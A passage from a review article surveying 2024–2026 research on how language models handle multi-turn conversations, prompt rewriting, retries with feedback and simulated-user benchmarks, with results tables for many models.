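In this formula, b(x) is the estimated probability that the user wants flight x, and m(x) is 1 if the interpretation allows that flight and 0 if not. An interpretation that rules out many likely flights gets a high score. The system deletes an interpretation, asks the user about it or leaves it alone, depending on its score.

In free-form test conversations on four subjects, Morosini and colleagues' method needed 46% to 79% fewer extra exchanges to recover than the best alternative they tried. The method requires a list of everything the user could want, which is reasonable for flights but hard to imagine for a wedding speech.

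A less demanding approach is to mark which earlier messages matter. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) rates each piece for its relevance to the final goal and shows the model the labelled pieces at the end. Task scores rose in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, by up to 37.7%. Like the recap, this method needs a signal that the last message has arrived, and real conversations usually don't provide one.

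### Newer models and edited replies

Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison with newer models. In one, Liu and colleagues put the pieces in a logical order, because the original method could reveal a detail before the thing it described. GPT-5.2's score on the four pass-or-fail tasks still fell to 48.5 when the prompt came in pieces. The paper reports a score of 92.7 with complete prompts, though the four task scores average 91.1.

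Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on all six of the original tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the scores fell by these amounts when the information came in pieces:

| Model | Points lost out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Every model's scores fell sharply on actions and database queries when the task was given in pieces. The drops on table captions were moderate and fairly similar across models, while those on code and mathematics varied much more between models. Summary scores changed least. Grok had the best average with complete prompts, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost the fewest points.

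The two newest models in the table lost less than GPT-4o, so the problem may be shrinking. However, these losses can only be compared within this study, because GPT-4o lost 19 points here and 28 in Laban and colleagues' results on the same set of questions. Li and colleagues graded each model's final answer rather than its best one, and they used the least random setting. None of these studies tests the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

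Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the drop in score. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points, only about a seventh of the roughly 19 points the five models had lost on average.

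That small average combines large changes in both directions. Actions improved by 22.3 points, while code got worse by 13.3, presumably because having a half-finished program helps. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the edit fixed 303 of 595 failures but broke 195 of 1,329 successes. Some of these answers might have changed on a second run even without the edit, but in a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edited versions still scored well above unedited reruns.

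The researchers then edited the model's replies, one at a time, in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these conversations, neutralising at least one reply improved the result. But most single edits made no difference to the result, and about one in nine made it worse. How recent a reply was did not predict whether removing it would help, so a user who deletes the latest bad answer may leave the harmful one in place.

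### When the model also searches or listens

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and splitting a question across messages can make that lookup fail too. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that require facts from several documents and turned them into conversations. They ran 1.5 million simulations with ten models and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matched the correct answer.

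Scores fell by 5.1 points (11.7%) when the search query contained all of the user's messages, and by 7.1 points (16.3%) when it contained only the latest one. With all the messages in the query, unreliability rose by 47% and aptitude hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points on average, while Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7.

Handa and Azad used the bulleted list to separate the effect of rewording from the effect of spreading the question over several messages:

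| How the system finds documents | Score with the complete question | Lost by rewording | Lost by spreading over messages | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 (a gain) | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG, which first picks out names | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No documents | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

For the keyword search, rewording the question caused the entire loss. Spreading the question over several messages helped, because each message triggered another search that could find what an earlier one had missed. Without the list as a control, the loss would have looked like another case of a model doing worse when a task is spread over several messages.

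Comparing only the original problems with the pieces can also lead to the opposite mistake, concluding that conversation helped. In a small study of spoken mathematics problems in *SCB*, Vesessook and Ruangtanusak (2026) found that GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% on the originals, 76.6% on the pieces and 81.6% on the list. All four commercial systems scored lower on the pieces than on the list, by between 5.0 and 25.3 percentage points.

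A fifth system, LEGO, scored 77.5% in every condition. It summarises the conversation and repeats the relevant parts to the model at each step. LEGO comes from the company that ran the study, and the paper doesn't report how many trials each score is based on, so the result is only a reason to test the idea properly.

### Training a model to wait

If models can solve a problem from a list but not from separate messages, they already have the necessary ability. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used that ability to train five small models in two stages. First, the models learned from example conversations to wait or ask for missing details until they had enough information to answer. Then the researchers gave one copy of each model the whole list and another copy the pieces, and trained the second copy to match the first one's word-by-word probabilities in the final answer.

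They measure success by the share of the original loss that training recovers:

(score in pieces after training − score in pieces before) / (score with the list before − score in pieces before)

For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, this is (82.4 − 61.2) / (89.4 − 61.2), or 75%. The five models recovered between 75% and 100% of the loss in mathematics. After a little extra training on the new formats, they also improved greatly on database queries and actions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 45.0 to 84.9 on actions. Scores on complete prompts stayed about the same except in the smallest model, which lost 7.6 points on the bulleted lists.

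The results support the idea that early answers hurt performance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage of training alone raised the mathematics score from 44.7 to 55.6, about two-fifths of the way to its score with the list. The results also count against Liu and colleagues' claim that larger models and better training alone cannot close the gap because users leave out information that no model can infer. In this benchmark, the user has supplied every fact by the last message.

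### A user who never objects

All of these results depend on how the simulated user behaves. It supplies the missing facts one after another, however good or bad the last answer was. It doesn't reword a request out of disappointment, misunderstand a reply, change its mind or give up. The simulators follow this script well. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) adapts the method and reports a manual check in which 98.6% of the messages meant to deliver a piece did so.

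Real users are less orderly than the simulated user. In the human conversations examined in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a third of users' messages only repeated information they had already given. Laban and colleagues cite another study in which annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat and succeeded only 34% of the time, whereas the simulated user always conveys the whole instruction eventually.

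For these reasons, Laban and colleagues think their figures probably understate how often models get lost in everyday use. That is plausible for people who never supply the missing detail, but real users can also correct the model's mistakes. Someone who saw a chocolate croissant on Andrew's list could say at once that there wasn't one. Liu and colleagues similarly note that the simulated user lets wrong assumptions stand, and that the model may take the silence as agreement. When Laban and colleagues checked the simulated conversations, they found corrections such as "No, I want to sort in XYZ way" were rare. The tests therefore can't show how much ordinary users' objections would reduce the loss.

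The simulated user's patience also makes the training method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their user is cooperative. They tried a version that states false values and later corrects them, and accuracy changed little, but they did not test a user who leaves. Most WildChat conversations ended after one answer. If a model that had learned to wait had replied with a question instead, some of those people might have left without an answer.

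## Whether better wording would have fixed the answer

A model can fail because a request arrives in pieces, even when the pieces together contain every fact. But many single prompts are vague or clumsy, so a poor answer may be partly due to the wording. Researchers have tested this by rewriting people's prompts and comparing the answers. Rewriting seems to help most with prompts that have already failed, and it can make other answers slightly worse. The share of failures that better wording would have prevented is still unknown, partly because the main study of real conversations changed both the prompt and the model that answered it.

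### Rewriting prompts that had disappointed users

In *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025), Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues started with English WildChat conversations of at least three exchanges. They looked for messages in which the user seemed dissatisfied, then went back to the prompt that had produced the disappointing answer, which in one example was just "Ruleta Casino". They kept only conversations with one of the five most common combinations of subject and purpose, such as seeking information about software, which left 4,927.

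A language model then rewrote each prompt. It first classified the prompt as needing no change, some change or a heavy rewrite, and listed what to improve. The new version had to keep the user's intent and include all relevant information from earlier in the conversation. The model also had to list any assumptions it made about what the user wanted.

The rewriter had the earlier conversation but not the disappointing answer or the user's complaint, so the experiment tests whether the user could have worded the original request better, not whether real users' second attempts work.

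In the main tests, the model that rewrote the prompt also answered the rewritten version. GPT-4o then compared the original prompt and answer with the new pair on a five-point scale. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated the new pair better.

| Model that rewrote and answered | Conversations with fewer than five exchanges | Five or more exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.2% | 81.2% |
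| Llama-3-70B | 56.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.5% | 42.2% |
| Ministral-3B | 43.9% | 39.3% |

Across all the conversations, GPT-4o's new answers won 79.6% of the time and lost 19.1%. Its win rate ranged from 73.3% for creative writing to 86.8% for questions about technology.

Sarkar and colleagues think rewriting worked better in longer conversations because the rewriter had more evidence of what the user wanted. Rewriting may also have helped by collecting scattered requirements into one prompt.

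These win rates don't show how many of the original answers failed because of how the prompts were worded. GPT-3.5 had written most of WildChat's answers, so GPT-4o would probably have beaten many of them even with the original prompts. The original answers were also included because users had disliked them, so pressing "regenerate" might have produced something better. Sarkar and colleagues did not have GPT-4o answer the original prompts too, a comparison that would have separated these effects from the effect of rewriting.

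Another of their tests does give some idea of how much the answering model matters. When Llama-3-8B rewrote the prompts and answered them itself, it won 36.5% of comparisons. The win rate rose to 58.9% when GPT-4o answered Llama's rewrites, and to 79.6% when GPT-4o also did the rewriting. The last increase is evidence that the prompt matters, because the answering model stayed the same. But that increase comes from comparing two rewriters, so it doesn't show that either improved on the user's original prompt.

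The judge may have favoured the new answers as well. It received each answer next to the prompt that had produced it, so an answer to a question the user hadn't quite asked could still look relevant. Five of the researchers checked 100 comparisons and were far less certain than GPT-4o. They gave one of the two most extreme scores in 12% of cases, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, and a neutral score in 23%. After the team dropped the neutral cases, human and model verdicts agreed moderately well (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.61).

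### What the rewriter had to assume

The same annotators judged that 74% of the rewrites strongly preserved the user's intent and 21% preserved it somewhat. They found assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations and considered about two-thirds of these very plausible. In one successful rewrite, GPT-4o assumed the user wanted a step-by-step guide; in an unsuccessful one, it assumed the user had Excel 2016.

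Plausible assumptions did not clearly lead to better answers. A guess about someone's version of Excel can be reasonable but wrong. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that early in a conversation, when a model has little information, it should ask a question instead of guessing.

Some rewrites failed for simpler reasons. When a prompt began with "modify:", the rewriter sometimes edited the user's text instead of improving the request. When users asked for explicit or otherwise forbidden content, the rewriter often produced an acceptable prompt that asked for something else.

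### Why users in an earlier study preferred their own prompts

An older experiment with ChatGPT's models seems to contradict these results. In *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (2024), Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues gave 211 people the beginnings of existing conversations and asked them to write the next message. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 sorted each message into one of 24 intents, such as wanting a tutorial or personal advice, and the participant confirmed or corrected the choice.

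The model then rewrote the message using a template for that intent and a summary of the conversation. The template for factual questions, for example, contained a request for a comprehensive, accurate response with references if possible. Participants received an answer to their own prompt and an answer to the rewrite, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they preferred.

They chose the answer to their own prompt 56.6% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 53.5% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 result was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that rewriting did harm, but it is very different from a win rate of nearly 80% for rewriting.

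The result cannot be explained by the model choosing the wrong intent, because Bodonhelyi and colleagues analysed only cases in which the participant agreed with the model's choice. However, an intent category describes only part of what someone wants. For example, a person who asks when a war ended has a factual question, but may want just a date rather than a comprehensive response with references.

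The two studies also used different judges. Participants in the 2024 experiment knew what they had meant and could notice when an answer didn't match it. GPT-4o had to infer what WildChat users meant, and it was told to judge which ending offered "a richer user experience", a criterion that may favour longer answers. Bodonhelyi and colleagues compared only answers within 10% of each other in length, while Sarkar and colleagues report no such control. Still, the 2024 participants were continuing someone else's conversation, so they may have cared less about the answer than a person with a real problem.

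Another difference is that Sarkar and colleagues rewrote only prompts that had failed. Suppose that 20 of every 100 prompts get a poor answer, and rewriting wins 80% of comparisons for those but only 40% for the other 80 prompts. Rewriting would then win 48 of the 100 comparisons overall, so both studies' results could be correct for the prompts they tested.

Research on mathematics problems supports this explanation. In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, solve each problem twice, then twice more if the two answers disagreed. The researchers then compared the original problems with simplified versions the model had written.

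| Benchmark | First two answers agreed: original wording | First two answers agreed: rewritten | Both pairs disagreed: original wording | Both pairs disagreed: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 63.4% | 61.1% | 4.1% | 27.8% |
| Gaokao (in English) | 87.3% | 85.8% | 20.0% | 58.0% |
| Math500 | 94.2% | 93.4% | 33.3% | 68.3% |

Rewriting greatly improved accuracy on problems where the model kept changing its answer, but slightly reduced accuracy where its first two answers matched. The original problems were complete, so the rewriter did not have to guess any missing information.

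Part of the gain may come from shorter answers rather than clearer wording. Each answer could be at most about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a simpler problem may need less working. With that limit, Lin and colleagues' full method, which rewrites a problem only after repeated disagreement, scored 15.5 points higher on OlympiadBench than a single attempt. When they doubled the limit, the advantage fell to 6.6 points.

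### Running the same prompts on two models

Running the same prompts on two models separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model more cleanly. Jahani and colleagues did this with DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in their picture-copying experiment. The latest version of their paper, published in April 2026, adds a second experiment in which 1,857 people designed logos.

Both experiments concern image generation, and the copying task gave participants a fixed goal they could see. Chatbot users often have only a rough idea of what they want, so the results can't show what share of poor chatbot answers is due to wording.

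In the copying task, the researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a fairly small difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer.

To find out how much these prompts had contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. Let Q(m, p) be the average score when model m receives prompts written by people who were using model p. The total gain then splits into two parts:

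Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)]

The first bracket is the model effect, the gain from giving the old prompts to the new model. The second is the prompting effect, the further gain from prompts that people wrote while using the new model.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Model effect | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (93%) |
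| Prompting effect | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.0577 (7%, not significant) |

The two tasks have different scales, and the parts do not add up exactly because the researchers estimated them separately.

The even split in the copying task depends on which prompts the researchers replayed. When they gave the DALL-E 3 group's prompts to DALL-E 2, the score changed by only 0.0020, which was not significant. By that comparison, prompts would account for at most about 12% of the gain. The more detailed prompts helped only with a model that could follow them, so part of the gain required both the better prompts and the better model.

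Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why people adapt, in which the quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort they put into prompting. If each unit of effort reduces the user's net benefit by k, the best effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs). When k is small, as the researchers assume, the best effort falls as the model improves. With s = 1 and k = 0.01, for example, raising θ from 0.5 to 1 cuts it from about 7.8 to 4.6. The formula predicts a negative prompting effect, the opposite of what happened in the copying task. The measured split doesn't depend on the formula, but the theory doesn't explain why people wrote longer, better prompts for DALL-E 3.

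### When software rewrites the prompt

A third group in each experiment used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts, the default for software connecting to DALL-E 3. In the copying task, the rewriting erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The remaining gain was 0.0069, slightly smaller than the 0.0084 gain from running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3 with much less rewriting.

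Jahani and colleagues found that when GPT-4 rewrote participants' prompts, it often added details or changed phrases in ways that didn't suit the task. For example, an extra tree might make a picture more attractive but less accurate as a copy. Participants also didn't know about the rewriting, so they couldn't tell whether an unwanted tree came from their own words or GPT-4's.

Automatic rewriting made no significant difference for the logos (a 3.2% larger gain, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to 12.1%). Participants worked from short briefs, such as one for a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Many designs could satisfy these briefs, so added details were less likely to be mistakes.

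The small prompting effect for logos is harder to interpret. A language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared pairs of logos, and the researchers converted its choices into a strength score β for each one. In the usual form of this method, the probability that logo i beats logo j is

1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

On that scale, the total gain of 0.8075 means a typical DALL-E 3 logo would beat a typical DALL-E 2 logo about 69% of the time. The prompting effect of 0.0577 alone would raise the win rate from 50%, which is chance, to about 51%.

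But the judge scored each logo only on how well it fitted the brief, so the score would not reflect the several prompts a participant may have spent moving towards a design they personally liked. Human raters disagreed so much about the logos that Jahani and colleagues could not use their choices to check the model's.

### Results that a model can produce but users cannot get

Even when a model is capable of producing exactly what someone wants, the person may not find a prompt that gets it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, divide a user's shortfall in the same spirit:

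(best possible result − result obtained) = (best possible result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − result obtained)

They call the two parts on the right the producibility gap and the steerability gap. To isolate the steerability gap, they used target images that a model had already generated. People had five attempts to recreate each target with the same model, so a failure could not mean that the model was unable to produce the image.

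Across ten image generators and 554 targets, raters found the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases, when chance would give 50%. Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, raters thought the user's first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model made from it.

Vafa and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement depended on understanding what had gone wrong. They had a language model write variations of each person's first prompt without access to the target or the resulting image. The best of these variations achieved 52% of the improvement that people achieved with their best attempt when the number of attempts was the same, and 87% when there were 20 variations. Some successful revisions may therefore work mainly because the user gets several results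 to choose from.

The researchers found much the same in a smaller test with chatbots. They asked 62 people to get a model to turn an ordinary headline into a target headline, without using any new words from the target. The final version was closer to the target than the first only about half the time. The ban on words made the task harder than most real requests, where users can type the phrase they want.

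### Wording, ability and unsettled goals

Rewording can repair an answer when the model has the necessary ability and information but misinterprets the request. In Lin and colleagues' examples, successful rewrites often spelled out a condition the model had missed. Better models can still be sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as freely downloadable models when the researchers changed individual words or added context.

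A user can look for this kind of problem by asking the same question in two new chats. If the answers contradict each other, a clearer version of the question is worth trying. Matching answers are less informative, since the model may make the same mistake both times. In Lin and colleagues' test, when the first two attempts at an OlympiadBench problem agreed, more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

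Many revisions that look like better wording actually add information. In *Substance Beats Style* (2024), Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues studied beginners writing prompts for code. The information in the prompts predicted success, while weak technical vocabulary was only correlated with failure. Students often got stuck making trivial edits. In *OnGoal* (2025), a study of a tool for tracking goals in a chat, people without the tool also tended to repeat similar prompts when the model seemed stuck, with little success. If the brother in the wedding example never mentions his one-minute limit, rewording the rest of the prompt will not help.

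No wording will help when the model cannot do the task. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of asking ChatGPT for a screenshot when it cannot take one. Less obvious cases include calculation errors, which Lin and colleagues found could persist after a rewrite. A user can sometimes supply what the model lacks, as the person asking about Nancy B. did by pasting in an account of the case, but that means doing part of the work themselves.

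Users also sometimes cannot describe what they want because they have not decided. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), which models how people form goals during a conversation, gives the example of someone who wants a poem about an animal. A draft about a dog makes them realise that they want the poem to be about a pet, but they have not yet thought of a cat. Asking "what type of pet?" would not help, because they could not answer. A rewriter that added "cat" to the prompt might please them, but it would be choosing for them rather than expressing their intent more clearly.

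*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of tools for creative work with AI, recommends different kinds of help depending on how much the user has decided. People with no settled goal benefit from seeing several possibilities, and people with a broad goal benefit from help breaking it down. Correcting the wording mainly helps people who already know what they want. Vafa and colleagues' results support offering choices even to people with a definite goal. When participants picked from images suggested by a system the researchers had trained to make useful suggestions, the last image was closer to the target than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% when they rewrote their prompts.

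## Tests that use simulated users or allow repeated attempts

A benchmark can measure what happens after a poor answer by giving the model another attempt. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models this way, and on one benchmark Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from last place to joint first. Other new tests have a language model play the user. Both kinds of test measure something that a single prompt misses, but their scores depend heavily on how informative the feedback is and how closely the simulated user resembles a person.

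### Up to five attempts

Yen and colleagues compare two ways of giving a model K attempts at a task. In the usual measure, Pass@K, the model answers the same prompt K times and never learns how its other attempts went. In Seq@K, each new prompt also contains the earlier attempts and feedback on them, and the run stops at the first success. The score is the share of tasks that the model solves within K attempts:

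Seq@K = (1/N) Σ P(at least one of the first K attempts at task i succeeds)

N is the number of tasks. With two attempts, this is the formula for success after one retry, with p set to 1 because the script always retries after a failure. Seq@1 is s, and Seq@2 is s + (1 − s) × r.

The table gives percentage results for two of the seven benchmarks. AdvancedIF tests whether a model follows complex instructions. HealthBench contains medical questions, and the researchers used a hard subset of them with a strict pass mark.

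| Model | AdvancedIF: one attempt | AdvancedIF: five independent | AdvancedIF: five with feedback | HealthBench: five independent | HealthBench: five with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.3 | 63.3 | 100 | 3.3 | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 100 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 93.3 | 7.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.3 | 78.3 | 96.7 | 3.3 | 60.0 |
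| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3 | 66.7 | 96.7 | 6.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 60.0 | 83.3 | 100 | 3.3 | 61.1 |

The feedback scores are somewhat optimistic because Yen and colleagues report each model's score with the kind of feedback that worked best for it. Most cells cover only 30 tasks, so a single task changes a score by more than three points.

With feedback, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7 on AdvancedIF but grew from 10.8 points to 51.7 on HumanEval Pro, a coding benchmark. A model's gain from extra independent attempts was almost unrelated to its gain from feedback (a correlation of −0.08). That estimate comes from 26 pairs of models and benchmarks and is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.31.

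Real users do give up, which can change the ranking again. On CLBench DKR, whose tasks come with long lists of requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% of tasks within five attempts and Gemini 3 Flash 27%. But Gemini gained most on its first retry, while Opus improved gradually:

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
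| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

Suppose that half of the remaining users gave up after every failure, whatever the task. Only half of the gain from the second attempt would then count, a quarter of the gain from the third, and so on. Opus would end at about 13.5% and Gemini at about 13.8%, so a lead of 23 points would disappear. (The two models received feedback in different styles from different critics, so even the original lead is only a rough comparison.)

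### How much the feedback reveals

On AdvancedIF, a model that failed could see the grader's verdict on every requirement. Few users could provide such complete feedback, and many re-attempts in WildChat contain no explanation of what went wrong.

On CLBench DKR, Yen and colleagues identified the requirements that a model's first attempt missed, then counted how many of them its best later attempt satisfied.

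| What the model received before trying again | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that did not know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that knew them | 73.8% |

Telling a model only that it was wrong worked no better than having it start from scratch. A detailed critique did not help either, unless the critic knew the grader's criteria. A user who knows exactly what is missing may therefore get much more from a retry than one who only senses that the answer is poor.

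Coding was partly an exception. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told only that its program had failed, its success rate was still 17 to 26 percentage points higher than with independent attempts, probably because it could find the bug by rereading its code. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash gained almost nothing from the same message.

### Retries that ignore the complaint

In the coding tests, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's retries and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's were identical to the model's previous attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never submitted the same answer twice in a row.

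One of Qwen's failures came from a defective task whose hidden tests called a function that the prompt never named. The feedback revealed the name, but Qwen resubmitted its code unchanged twice, then described the mismatch as a copy-paste error in the problem and still kept the wrong name. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt.

Other retries changed something the feedback was not about. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side hustles who had to decline off-topic questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. In each later attempt, GPT-5.2 kept the argument about painting and changed only the side hustle it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions.

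To estimate how often this happens, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 retries with the feedback before them. It labeled 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. A second Claude model agreed with about 80% of a sample of these labels, but no human checked them.

Even when the model addressed every complaint on a retry, it sometimes failed because it broke a requirement it had met before. This happened most often on the two benchmarks with many requirements per task. A user who asks for one correction therefore has to recheck the rest of the answer.

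### Messages from less-than-ideal users

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, studied how users' messages make tasks harder. They randomly sampled 1,000 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4 or later models and had GPT-5.4 sort each into one of seven classes. GPT-5.4 placed 22.6% in the six "non-ideal" classes. The most common of these was underspecification, followed by too much information and then made-up details, such as a setting that doesn't exist. The others were switching goals, contradictory requirements, and impatience or hostility.

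This is not an estimate of how often people revise, because a vague first prompt counts as non-ideal even if the user never writes again, and a clear, polite correction may count as ideal.

The researchers then built a benchmark called RUT-Bench from these types. It has 234 tasks in which the model must operate software by calling functions, for example to book a room. A language model wrote ideal user messages for each task and rewrote them in six non-ideal ways, for a total of 1,638 tests. These are the success rates, in percent, for four of the 19 models:

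| Model | Ideal | Underspecified | Made-up details | Impatient | All seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 24.8 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.9 | 28.6 | 32.1 | 38.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 24.8 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.9 | 23.5 | 19.7 | 40.6 | 32.8 |

Missing details did the most harm, but more than half of the tasks failed even with ideal messages. The overall scores weight each type equally, so six-sevenths of the test is non-ideal, compared with less than a quarter of the WildChat sample. If the types were as common as in WildChat, GPT-5.4's overall score would be about 40% to 42%, only two to four points below its score with ideal users.

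RUT-Bench is based on real conversations, but it does not include revision as such. A model wrote all the user's messages in advance (an average of 1.69 per test), so they cannot respond to the tested model's mistakes or answer its questions. Yang and colleagues also required that any missing detail be one the tested model could infer from the conversation. This rewards inferring over asking, but in real conversations the model often has no access to the missing detail, such as the brother's one-minute limit.

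### A simulated user who reacts

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose messages depend on the assistant's answers. It has 490 scenarios with hidden facts and a plan for revealing them. After each answer, a language model records what the assistant did, such as asking a question or breaking a requirement. Fixed rules then determine the user's next move, such as correcting the assistant or supplying a fact, and a language model writes the message.

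Using these rules, the system delivered the planned test correctly in 35 of 40 sample scenarios. A language model that received the whole scenario and chose what to reveal delivered it correctly in only three.

In one scenario, a bakery owner with two part-time employees plans a modest partnership with a coffee shop. Over several messages, the owner adds daily 6 a.m. deliveries, a staffed counter, catering and an online store, then asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model must point out that the bakery cannot do all this. The table gives the pass rates, in percent, for the four highest-scoring of nine models. (The paper disguises some names, so "Claude Opus 4.6" and "GPT-5.5" are the likely identities of two of them.)

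| Model | Keeping track of changed facts | Growing requests | Goals that no longer make sense | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.0 | 44.3 | 54.4 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91.0 | 34.2 | 29.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 25.3 | 12.3 | 52.7 |

The models remembered the facts well but often went along with a plan those facts ruled out. Some of these failures are debatable, since a real bakery owner might want the full plan anyway. Three people checked 100 scenarios and judged 87 sound on all counts, including the fairness of the pass criteria.

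### The same request with and without a conversation

Chen and colleagues also tested whether failures disappeared when the model received all the user's facts and requests in one prompt. Failures had largely disappeared this way with the benchmark questions that Laban and colleagues split into pieces. Chen and colleagues retested 320 cases that had consistently failed, using an earlier set of scenarios and four models. According to their category figures, 160 of these cases then passed consistently.

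The results behind this average varied widely. A single prompt fixed 52 of 64 failures to keep track of facts, but only one of 64 failures to abandon an outdated goal. It also caused some cases that had passed to fail. Among cases that had passed, 91% still did so for keeping track of facts, compared with 55% for growing requests and three of 22 for outdated goals. Chen and colleagues write that these cases were largely unaffected, but that is true only of the first group. Spreading a request over several messages is therefore not always the cause of failure, and may sometimes help the model detect a problem.

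*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) matched the two conditions more closely. The researchers took complete prompts from AlpacaEval and placed up to seven related exchanges before each one. Each prompt contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation could only help or distract it. GPT-4.1 then compared the model's answer after the conversation with its answer to the same prompt alone. A score below 50% means the conversation made answers worse.

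| Model | Share of comparisons won by the answer after a conversation |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |

Nine of the ten models Graf and colleagues tested scored below 50%, so earlier conversation can make a model's answers somewhat worse even when the final request is complete. But the earlier user messages are new requests on related topics, not corrections, and an older GPT-4 model wrote all the earlier answers, so the test does not show how a model handles a complaint about its own mistake.

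*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to revision because its users add and replace requirements. It inserts instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, such as "All responses must be snarky", into scripted conversations with 50 user messages. When a new requirement replaced an old one, accuracy returned to about its starting level, then fell again. When requirements accumulated to three, models eventually did worse than when they received all three at the start. The best of the 11 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, ended below 60% accuracy in this condition.

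### How simulated users differ from people

Researchers can use simulated users to make a test interactive without recruiting anyone, but the simulated users have to react roughly as people would. Three studies from 2026 directly compared simulated users with real ones. Two used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests such as returning an order or changing a flight.

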